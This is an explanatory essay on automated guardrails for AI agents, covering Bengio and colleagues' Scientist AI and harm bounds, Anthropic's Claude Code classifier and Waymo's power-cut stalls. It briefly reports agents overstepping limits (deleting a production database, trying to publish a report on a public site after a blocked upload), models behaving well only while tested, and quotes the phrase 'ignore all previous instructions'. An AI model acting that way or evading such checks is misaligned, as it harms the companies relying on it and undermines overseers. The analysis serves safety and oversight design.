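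An agent could also learn to prefer actions that people can reverse. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) notes that correcting an agent's goal is futile once the agent has made the right goal impossible to achieve. If a factory robot with a badly specified goal breaks expensive equipment, fixing the goal doesn't repair the equipment. His method rewards an agent for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In his experiments, agents trained this way behaved cautiously even when he generated the other goals at random.

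Turner also describes a game in which the agent learns its real goal only later. Until then, it does best by acting in ways that work well across the goals it might turn out to have. An agent that expected to hear from the engineer in the morning would have a reason to archive the database overnight instead of deleting it.

Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing customers' data, cannot be undone. Even where a backup exists, the agent must not be able to delete it, as the agent at PocketOS could.

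## How does automated refusal work without waiting for a person?

Undo and staged deletion can't recall a sent email or restore a database whose only copy is gone. A guardrail can block the sending or deletion beforehand, even while the engineer is asleep, if it estimates that the risk of harm is above its limit. Safety then depends on how good the estimate is and on whether the program that produces it has goals of its own.

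### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 because nobody yet knows how to give a powerful agent goals that reliably keep it safe. An agent that chooses its outputs to bring about some result might also mislead whoever is checking it, which would make it useless as a guardrail. In their account, dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

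The system would have two parts: a world model that proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If asked whether a certain command would destroy data that the company needs, the system might give a probability of 0.03. It would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

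To act as a guardrail, the system works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them. If that probability is above the limit, it rejects the action. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might get around it.

Bengio and colleagues would start by adapting existing language models. They would later train a Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human-like goals. The immediate goal of LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

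In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls the tests that developers run before releasing a model spot checks. A model may pass them and still do something dangerous in a situation that nobody tested, or it may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A guardrail assesses each action as it arises, so nobody has to foresee every situation.

### When to ask and when to block

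A deferential agent asks because it is unsure what people want, and they can tell it. Guardrails mostly deal with uncertainty about how the world works, which people may share. If an engineer knows no more than the agent about whether anything uses a database, waking her won't settle the matter, and the safe course is to leave the database alone.

Uncertainty about the world doesn't by itself justify blocking an action, though. In the database example, a deletion with a 5 per cent chance of harm is still worth $450 on average, so an agent that maximises average value would go ahead. A guardrail refuses such a deletion only if somebody has set its limit on the chance of harm low enough. A company that cared only about average value would set the limit at about 9 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent would be right if a harmful deletion cost $19,000 instead of $10,000, so choosing the limit means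 deciding how bad the harm is.

A Scientist AI would also be unsure what a safety rule means, so the contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty is not absolute. Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete customer records, and the database holds an old test copy of them. If the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that the rule covers test copies, it blocks the deletion. Blocking is safe here, but it forgoes the engineer's answer, which could have settled the question in one sentence.

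### Which theory should the guardrail use?

Several theories may fit the data equally well but imply different probabilities of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability of harm, without knowing which theory is true.

The paper describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Using the committee's highest harm estimate never understates the danger, but one very pessimistic member could stop almost everything. The paper therefore also considers how plausible each theory is.

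Each theory starts with a prior, which is its probability before the guardrail sees any data. The guardrail calculates the theory's posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability the theory gave to the data, then rescaling the results for all the theories so they add up to 1. The variable H equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Each theory gives a probability that H will be 1 if the agent takes the proposed action.

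Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the idle database. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the database | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Somebody may use it now and then | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| A scheduled job needs it | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The simplest estimate is the posterior-weighted average, which is the sum of the last column. It is 0.035, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 allows the deletion. More than half of that 0.035 comes from a theory with a posterior of only 2 per cent. If that theory is true, the deletion will almost certainly do damage.

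More evidence can change the answer considerably. Suppose a search of the company's code finds a script that mentions the database. The chance of finding one is 1 per cent under the first theory, 20 per cent under the second and 90 per cent under the third. The posterior probabilities of the three theories become 0.21, 0.37 and 0.42, and the average probability of harm rises to about 45 per cent. But if nobody runs the search, the guardrail has to decide with the original numbers.

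Proposition 3.3 gives a more cautious rule than averaging. The guardrail uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and estimated harm. In the table this is the third theory, so the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

The proof relies on the true theory having a higher posterior than any other once there is enough data. The chosen theory's product of posterior and harm estimate is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no higher, its harm estimate must be at least as high. The proof also assumes that the theories are all different and form a list, possibly an infinite one, that includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.

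The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough, and before that point, raising one theory's estimate of the danger can turn a refusal into permission. If the first theory's harm probability were 0.04 instead of 0.001, its product would be 0.036, the largest of the three. The guardrail would then use 0.04 as its estimate and allow the deletion it had previously refused. A rule based on the average would change from permission to refusal, because the average would rise to 0.07.

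Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independent observations, which an agent usually violates because its actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps.

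The first theory always counts. The second has a posterior of 0.08 out of a combined 0.98 for the first two, a fraction of about 0.082. The third theory's fraction is 0.02. If α is 0.05, the first two theories count, the highest harm estimate among them is 0.2, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If α is 0.1, with the same evidence and limit, only the first theory counts, the estimate is 0.001, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

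The proof works because evidence rarely weighs heavily against a true theory. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times that prior, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the guardrail considers the true theory at every step. As long as it does, its estimate can't be below the true probability of harm.

If the three theories began with equal priors, α = 0.05 would give at least an 85 per cent chance that the guardrail never underestimates the harm, and α = 0.1 would give at least 70 per cent. For 95 per cent, α would have to be below about 0.017, so the third theory would also count and the estimate would be 0.9. With thousands of theories, each prior is tiny, so a strong guarantee needs an α so small that some very implausible theories count.

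The paper's Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound for the same kind of data. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. For the three theories at 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 1.08, which is useless because no probability is above 1.

A small α can also help protect the evidence. Suppose that H means the company lost data under one theory, and that the error log recorded a loss under another. As long as the log works, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can show which is right. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably consider both. If tampering with the log counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

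All these bounds assume the true theory is on the list. If no theory on the list includes the accountant who opens the database by hand every January, the guardrail may underestimate the danger whatever value of α its designers choose.

### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and the agent can see them. An arm's average reward is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds some random variation. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories and learns from every reward.

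If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends in a "death". The researchers set the threshold at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. They had in mind cases where safety conflicts with what the user wants to maximise, such as profit.

An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. Before each one, a guardrail rules out every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit, and if it rules out all ten, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four types of guardrail at several limits. One type "cheated" by using the true theory.

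| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low limits, but many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No deaths at low limits; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | Very cautious, much like Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it blocks almost everything |
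| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rarely blocks; more reward, up to a point |

Taking more risk eventually lowered the average reward, because at a limit of 0.1 and a high α, too many episodes ended early. With α in the middle of the range, Proposition 4.5 performed much like plain averaging, sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths and sometimes the reverse. The experiment shows that α controls how cautious the guardrail is, but it gives little reason to prefer Proposition 4.5's more complicated rule to averaging.

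A risk limit that looks reasonable can easily fail. The cheating guardrail used the exact risk of every pull and still allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each pull separately. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of dying. Likewise, if each of sixty deletions in a night had a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, at least one would do harm on about 6 per cent of nights.

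In a separate test without blocking, the researchers compared the estimates from Proposition 4.5 with the true risks. For larger values of α, the estimates were too high, and therefore safe, much more often than the proposition guarantees. But among arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, they were usually too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. A company that checked only how often its guardrail overestimated the risk could miss the same problem.

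The researchers could calculate every posterior exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. A guardrail for real software would have to approximate posteriors over a far larger set, and the paper leaves open how to correct the resulting errors.

### Could the guardrail have an agenda?

The bounds for the slot machine rest on the assumption that the guardrail is honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's main theoretical work of that year, tries to justify this assumption. It argues that a predictor is unlikely to acquire a hidden goal if its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

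The first step would be to relabel the training data so that the predictor learns direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and almost everything else as a record of what somebody said. If an old wiki page describes a database as unused, the predictor learns that the page's author wrote this, and estimates separately whether it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" would also become a record that somebody wrote those words, and so should have little influence on the predictor.

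Under the second requirement, "consequence-invariance", developers may train the predictor to forecast what would happen if people acted on its answers, but they mustn't reward it, or choose one version over another, because of what actually happens. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. The requirement means that a predictor would gain nothing in training from making its forecasts come true.

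The surrounding software does consider consequences, using explicit rules that people can inspect. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. The guardrail then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user receives only the word "noprediction".

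The 2026 version compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, whereas the earlier rules use only the risk of acting. This seems better in cases like the disk that is filling up, where doing nothing is also dangerous. But the comparison uses log-odds, which measure relative changes. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, but release one that raised it from 50 to 60 per cent. The paper also assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, and says that other cases need separate analysis.

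The main result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with its own guardrail in place. The theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

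Someone still has to show that C and R are both small. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours harm, and the argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 crucial replies to each, so a guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each error had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of this would be 10^−20,000.

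The paper gives that figure only for a sense of scale, and as an estimate it would be far too optimistic. A guardrail that underrates one manipulative reply will probably underrate similar replies to every other user, so the errors would tend to occur together. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the paper concedes that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and it hasn't yet shown that R is small in any specific scenario.

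The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. A guardrail that has no data about the quarterly billing job may allow the deletion, and the invoices will be lost. Missing data is probably the more common danger for the company in the database example. The theorem also doesn't show that a series of individually acceptable answers is safe as a whole, which is the same problem as the 25 pulls on the slot machine.

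### What refusal gains

LawZero's argument is theoretical, but ordinary guardrails already avoid several of the problems with human approval. They don't need anyone to be awake, and they decide at machine speed, although the estimate takes some computing time. When a guardrail checks a command before it runs, the agent waits for the decision, whereas a person at PocketOS would have had to intervene in time.

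A company can also run more copies of a guardrail as it adds agents, which is much easier than finding hundreds of reviewers for a fleet like OpenAI's. A guardrail doesn't tire, either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat while the human testers' fell. But the copies all have the same blind spots, so if one would let an agent delete the billing database, the others would too. A second engineer might remember what the database was for.

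The guardrail still has to distinguish good deletions from bad ones. Suppose it assigns every idle database the same 5 per cent chance of being in use, as the agent does. Any limit will then block either every deletion or none. Blocking them all prevents an average of $500 in harm per deletion but gives up $950 in benefits, so the company would be better off without the guardrail. The guardrail helps only if its estimates are generally higher for the databases that are in use.

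With a catch rate of k and a false-block rate of f, the average gain from the guardrail, compared with deleting without any check, is

kL − 9.5f

where L = 5 is the average harm that a perfect reviewer would prevent. Anthropic's classifier caught 89 per cent of the planted commands. If a guardrail did as well with databases and wrongly blocked 5 per cent of good deletions, an illustrative figure, the gain would be 4.45 − 0.475, or about 3.98.

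For an agent that acts on timeout, the gain from human review was pkL − c, where p was the chance of a timely answer and c the loss from waiting. The gain from a guardrail depends on neither p nor c, if we ignore the cost of computing, but false blocks reduce it. The table compares some possible guardrails with a person who always answers at once, catches as few harmful deletions as Anthropic's testers and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of good ones.

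| Reviewer | k | f | Average gain | Harmful deletions per 1,000 cases | Good deletions blocked per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, always available | 0.136 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 43.2 | 28.5 |
| Guardrail | 0.89 | 0.05 | 3.98 | 5.5 | 47.5 |
| Guardrail with more false blocks | 0.89 | 0.20 | 2.55 | 5.5 | 190 |
| Very strict guardrail | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 475 |
| Guardrail that blocks everything | 1 | 1 | −4.50 | 0 | 950 |

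A gain of 3.98 is almost exactly what the company would get from a perfect engineer who always answered in time, if waking her cost $100. But the catch rate of 0.89 comes from an ordinary language-model classifier tested on clearly dangerous commands. A database that looks idle but is still read by one quarterly job is a much harder case. The 2026 paper has no experiments, so it gives no catch rate for a Scientist AI.

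False blocks matter more when harm is rare. In the second row of the table, slightly more than half of the blocked deletions are good. If only one deletion in 200 were harmful, the same guardrail would block about eleven good deletions for every harmful one. It would then cost the company about $5 a request on average, even though it caught 89 per cent of the harmful deletions.

Better engineering can reduce false blocks, but for some rules it can't eliminate them without letting some forbidden outputs through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the rule. A ban on writing any program that would ever delete a live database doesn't meet this condition, because no algorithm can determine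 for every program whether it would. A guardrail that blocks all the forbidden programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

The proof does not show how often such cases occur in ordinary work, where a guardrail might still make few mistakes. A company can also choose a narrower rule that a computer can check exactly, such as a ban on running one particular delete command, but the agent could still delete the same data with a different command.

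## Where does automated refusal still depend on people?

An automated guardrail can enforce a ban on one delete command exactly, without a person reviewing each action, but people still have to decide what its rules should be. For example, somebody has to decide that deleting a live database is the harm to prevent and that deleting a test copy is not.

### Deciding what counts as harm

In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, people name a harmful event in ordinary language, such as the loss of data a company needs. Bengio and colleagues say this choice is very difficult and should be made by people because it is a question of values. They think a definition that could withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve AI alignment by itself. Their 2025 proposal compares the task to writing a law that nobody can evade while obeying its letter.

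They reply that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because developers never train the predictor to pursue or avoid the event. A mistake in the definition changes only what the guardrail blocks. That is a fair answer for a predictor that only answers questions, but a capable agent working towards a goal may find the gaps in whatever definition its guardrail uses.

The timing is much better than at an approval gate. The company can write its definition during working hours, with an engineer, a lawyer and an accountant, and test it on last year's deletions. But competence matters more, because one definition governs every later case. Users who set their own limits have a discouraging record. Nearly all the Claude Code users who wrote their own rules for shell commands had rules that allowed practically anything, and Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched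 off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

Ready-made rules help. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier in Claude Code normally blocks the agent from deleting a database it didn't create in that session, unless the user has named the database. An instruction to "clean up anything idle" would not be enough to delete the company's database, but naming it could be, even if the engineer who named it didn't know about the quarterly billing job.

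Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling the agent to wait for a review. The classifier enforces these limits by rereading the conversation at each check. It doesn't store them, so a limit is lost if the software shortens the conversation and drops the message that set it. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent seems to have been lost this way. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must stay in force.

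Somebody also has to choose the probability limit. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the risk of a single answer from the total risk of everything the system does while in use. They leave to future work the details of how to divide the total risk among individual answers. Suppose the company accepts a 1 per cent chance that a night's sixty deletions include a harmful one. If the risks are independent, each deletion can have at most about a 0.017 per cent chance of harm. If the company instead means 1 per cent over a year of such nights, the limit for each deletion falls to about one in two million, and the guardrail might block nearly all of them. The company has to choose the period based on how much risk it wants to take, which can't be determined by collecting more data about databases.

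A company could give the guardrail examples of harm instead of a definition. The method Bengio and colleagues used for their harm bounds doesn't require developers to write down a safety rule, but it does need data about harm. They leave the source of that data to future work and consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand.

Human labels also leave out dangers that people miss. Anthropic tested an earlier classifier on 52 real actions, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later.

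Suppose agents attempt 60 obviously dangerous actions and 40 subtly dangerous ones, and people notice 50 of the first kind and 2 of the second. A classifier that stops 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones would stop about 87 per cent of the actions people noticed, but only 58 per cent of all the dangerous actions. Tests with invented attacks can cover some of the dangers people failed to notice, and Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but people can only write tests for dangers that someone has thought of.

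### When refused actions come back

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule the action broke, and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do next.

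The software handles most blocks without a person, but after three in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, automatic review resumes. Users can't change these limits. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached either limit, but its current documentation says the action stays blocked and the agent continues without it.

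False blocks cause fairly little disruption in this design, because the agent typically just has to try another way. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. Vorwerck's (2026) article about Anthropic's customers, *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block.

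Even rare appeals add up across a large fleet. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 100 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes for each appeal.

| Share of actions that reach a person | Requests a day | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000,000 | 4,167 |
| 10 per cent | 100,000 | 417 |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 42 |
| 0.4 per cent | 4,000 | 17 |

The second row resembles a system that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, built before Anthropic released its classifier. Its small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

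If 1 per cent of cases are appealed, a guardrail cuts the human work by a factor of a hundred, but the company still needs 42 shifts a day, or about 60 if reviewers are to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Two minutes per appeal may also be too short, because the easy cases no longer reach people. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 daily appeals would take 208 shifts.

Reviewing appeals is a better use of human attention than answering ordinary prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the guardrail blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it blocks 890 dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. Nearly one blocked action in five is dangerous, so someone who reviews appeals sees dangerous actions about 180 times as often as someone who reviews everything. The appeals reviewer also knows that the guardrail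 blocked the action, and why.

A human reviewer can undo a guardrail's work by approving actions it has blocked. If a guardrail blocked 890 of 1,000 dangerous actions and sent them all to reviewers who caught only 13.6 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 769 would go ahead after all. The guardrail and the reviewers together would stop just 12 per cent of dangerous actions. If agents found a safe alternative nine times out of ten, and only a tenth of the blocked actions reached reviewers, the combined figure would be 81 per cent. Reviewers who see a warning will presumably do better than the testers, who saw none, but the result still depends heavily on how many blocked actions reach a person and how carefully that person reads them.

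Some users choose to review certain actions themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off automatic mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Both chose these cases in advance and are at their desks when the requests come, which is about the best situation for an approval gate.

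### When doing nothing does harm

Inaction isn't always as safe as blocking a database deletion, which leaves the data in place. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail that checks an agent's actions needs a conservative default action to use when the proposed one looks too risky.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it began operating, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

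In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose well above normal from about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so the basic procedure mostly worked.

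But the stops did harm. Fortune (2025) reported on videos of cars halted in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

These cars had stopped to request permission, but a guardrail that blocked every doubtful crossing would have stopped them in the same place. One waiting car is usually just a nuisance, but many waiting at once block the street. Similarly, when trading firms paused separately in 2010, the pauses protected each firm but left the market short of buyers. According to an article from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car might then require moving another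 first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

A moving vehicle needs a prepared fallback, such as pulling over where it won't block traffic. Waymo instructed its cars to do this when it suspended service. The fallback also has to work when hundreds of cars use it at the same time.

In an operating theatre, waiting can be more dangerous than acting. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is falling, and the program that controls it proposes a larger dose of a drug. The larger dose has a 3 per cent chance of causing serious harm, while leaving the dose unchanged has a 20 per cent chance. A guardrail with a 1 per cent limit that considers only the proposed action would block the larger dose and leave the patient in much more danger. It should at least estimate the risk of doing nothing too. The hospital could also have the program fall back on a smaller dose that anaesthetists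 have approved beforehand, and sound an alarm so that the anaesthetist in the room can decide on the rest.

A network under attack is a harder case, because an opponent can exploit the fallback. Suppose an intruder is copying customer records, and a defensive program proposes to disconnect the server, which would also stop customers' payments. If the guardrail forbids any interruption to payments, it blocks the disconnection and the copying continues. The company could decide in advance to cut every connection except the one to the payment system. But an intruder who knew this plan could try to send the records out through that connection, or trigger the fallback to disrupt everything else.

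Sometimes every option, including doing nothing, is above the limit. The guardrail then has to choose the least harmful option rather than just refuse. Bengio and colleagues would leave such choices to the explicit rules outside the predictor. People have to write those rules, which takes the same foresight as writing any other rule in advance.

A fallback also gives people only a limited time to step in. A parked car can wait for hours, but a small dose may keep a patient stable for only a few minutes, so the hospital still needs an anaesthetist who can arrive within that time.

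### The guardrail's own limits

For each action, a guardrail that uses one of the cautious rules has to search for a plausible theory that predicts a high chance of harm, while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues list this search as an open problem and suggest training a neural network beforehand to find such theories quickly.

That would save time but introduce approximation errors, another of their open problems. In the earlier idle-database example, a guardrail cautious enough to consider all three theories would put the chance of harm at 0.9. If the network missed the theory that a scheduled job needs the database, the estimate would drop to 0.2.

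Anthropic's classifier shows a similar trade-off in practice. A fast first stage gives a yes or no without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flagged and allows many of them.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Dangerous real actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
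| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If almost all of the million daily actions in the fleet example were harmless, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 85,000 of them, and both stages together would wrongly block about 4,000. The second stage saves people a lot of work, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might, for instance, treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The surest way to find out what the user meant is still to ask.

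A guardrail can also fail to return a decision. If Anthropic's server returns no decision on an action, Claude Code blocks the action, and after ten such failures in a row it can stop work. So a guardrail, like a human overseer, has some probability of responding in time and a default for when it doesn't. Blocking is the right default for the database, but it could be fatal for the patient with falling blood pressure.

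More data may not fix a guardrail's excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which could make the guardrail much less restrictive but again requires a person who is available and knows how to act safely.

The harm bounds assume that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft essay that the discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected, argues that nobody can check this assumption independently. For an agent that does open-ended work, checking it would mean showing that the guardrail's model of the world is good enough, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

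Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design partly answers this objection, because a theory can be a text or program of any length, so it is hard to name a scientific model that the set would leave out. The essay also overstates the problem when it claims that nothing is left of the guarantee if the true theory is missing. With independent observations, the guardrail's beliefs would settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be very close overall and still be wrong about the one event that matters. For example, a theory that leaves out the accountant who opens the database by hand every January would be right on about 364 days a year. The essay's main objection therefore stands, and somebody who knows the business still has to look for what the guardrail has left out.

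When every agent uses the same guardrail, its errors repeat across all of them. An 89 per cent catch rate could mean that the guardrail stops 89 per cent of attempts at every kind of harm, or that it stops every attempt at 89 kinds of harm and none at eleven others. Suppose agents at a thousand companies each try to delete a database that looks idle but is needed for a quarterly job. If the guardrail misjudges this kind of case, it may allow all thousand deletions. A thousand engineers who each had an independent 13.6 per cent chance of noticing would save about 136 of the databases. The guarantee in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper covers only a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact.

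Sharing has an advantage too, because one correction reaches every copy. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier for two weeks, and then improved it using the attacks that had succeeded. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Retraining a thousand engineers would take far longer, but Anthropic could start correcting the classifier only after people had found its errors.

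### Supervising the guardrail

Somebody has to notice when the guardrail is wrong and have the authority to change it. This work is mostly slower than approving actions one by one and makes different demands on people.

| Condition | Approving each action | Supervising the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Somebody must be available whenever an agent asks | Office hours are enough for rules and audits, but appeals and serious faults need somebody on call |
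| Quick | An answer must come before the point of no return or the timeout | Days or weeks are enough to revise a rule, but a fault that affects every copy needs a fast response |
| Attentive | The reviewer must read every request, though most are harmless | The supervisor must watch for patterns and check samples, including actions the guardrail allowed |
| Competent | The reviewer must understand this action and this system | The supervisor must understand many systems, how the guardrail fails and what a change to it will affect |

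People notice a guardrail's mistaken refusals more easily than its mistaken approvals. Engineers will complain when the guardrail blocks their work, but a dangerous action that it allows looks like any other until somebody finds the damage. A supervisor who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about excessive caution and tend to loosen the rules.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI refusals. Researchers have large collections of safe requests for testing whether a model refuses too often, but no systematic way to measure how often an agent goes ahead when it should stop. Anthropic's tests with dangerous actions are a partial exception, though they cover one product and mostly the dangers its testers thought of.

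Random checks are slow to find rare errors. Suppose that one in every 10,000 actions is harmful and the guardrail wrongly allows it, which amounts to 100 a day across the fleet. Reviewers who read 500 randomly chosen actions a day, which takes about two shifts, have a 5 per cent chance each day of seeing a harmful one, even if they recognise it immediately. They would need 20 days on average, and by then about 2,000 harmful actions would have gone through, unless somebody noticed the damage first. Planting 100 known dangerous actions a week would reveal a drop in the catch rate from 89 to 70 per cent much sooner, but only for the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

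Noticing a fault doesn't help much without the authority to fix it. During the San Francisco power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers knew that cars were blocking streets, but only Waymo could change what the fleet did. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about three and eight o'clock. The calls totalled more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. Most of the city's reports of trouble with driverless cars came between six and eight, after Waymo had suspended the service, so clearing the streets took hours even after the right decision.

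Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that the cars there ask for confirmation less often. One decision about a whole area can now replace many separate confirmations, but a mistake in marking the area would affect every car in it.

The city would like to help check such changes, but it can't see the records of where each car stopped and for how long, because Waymo treats them as confidential. The city's emergency planners therefore can't tell whether the new rules would have let the ambulance through.
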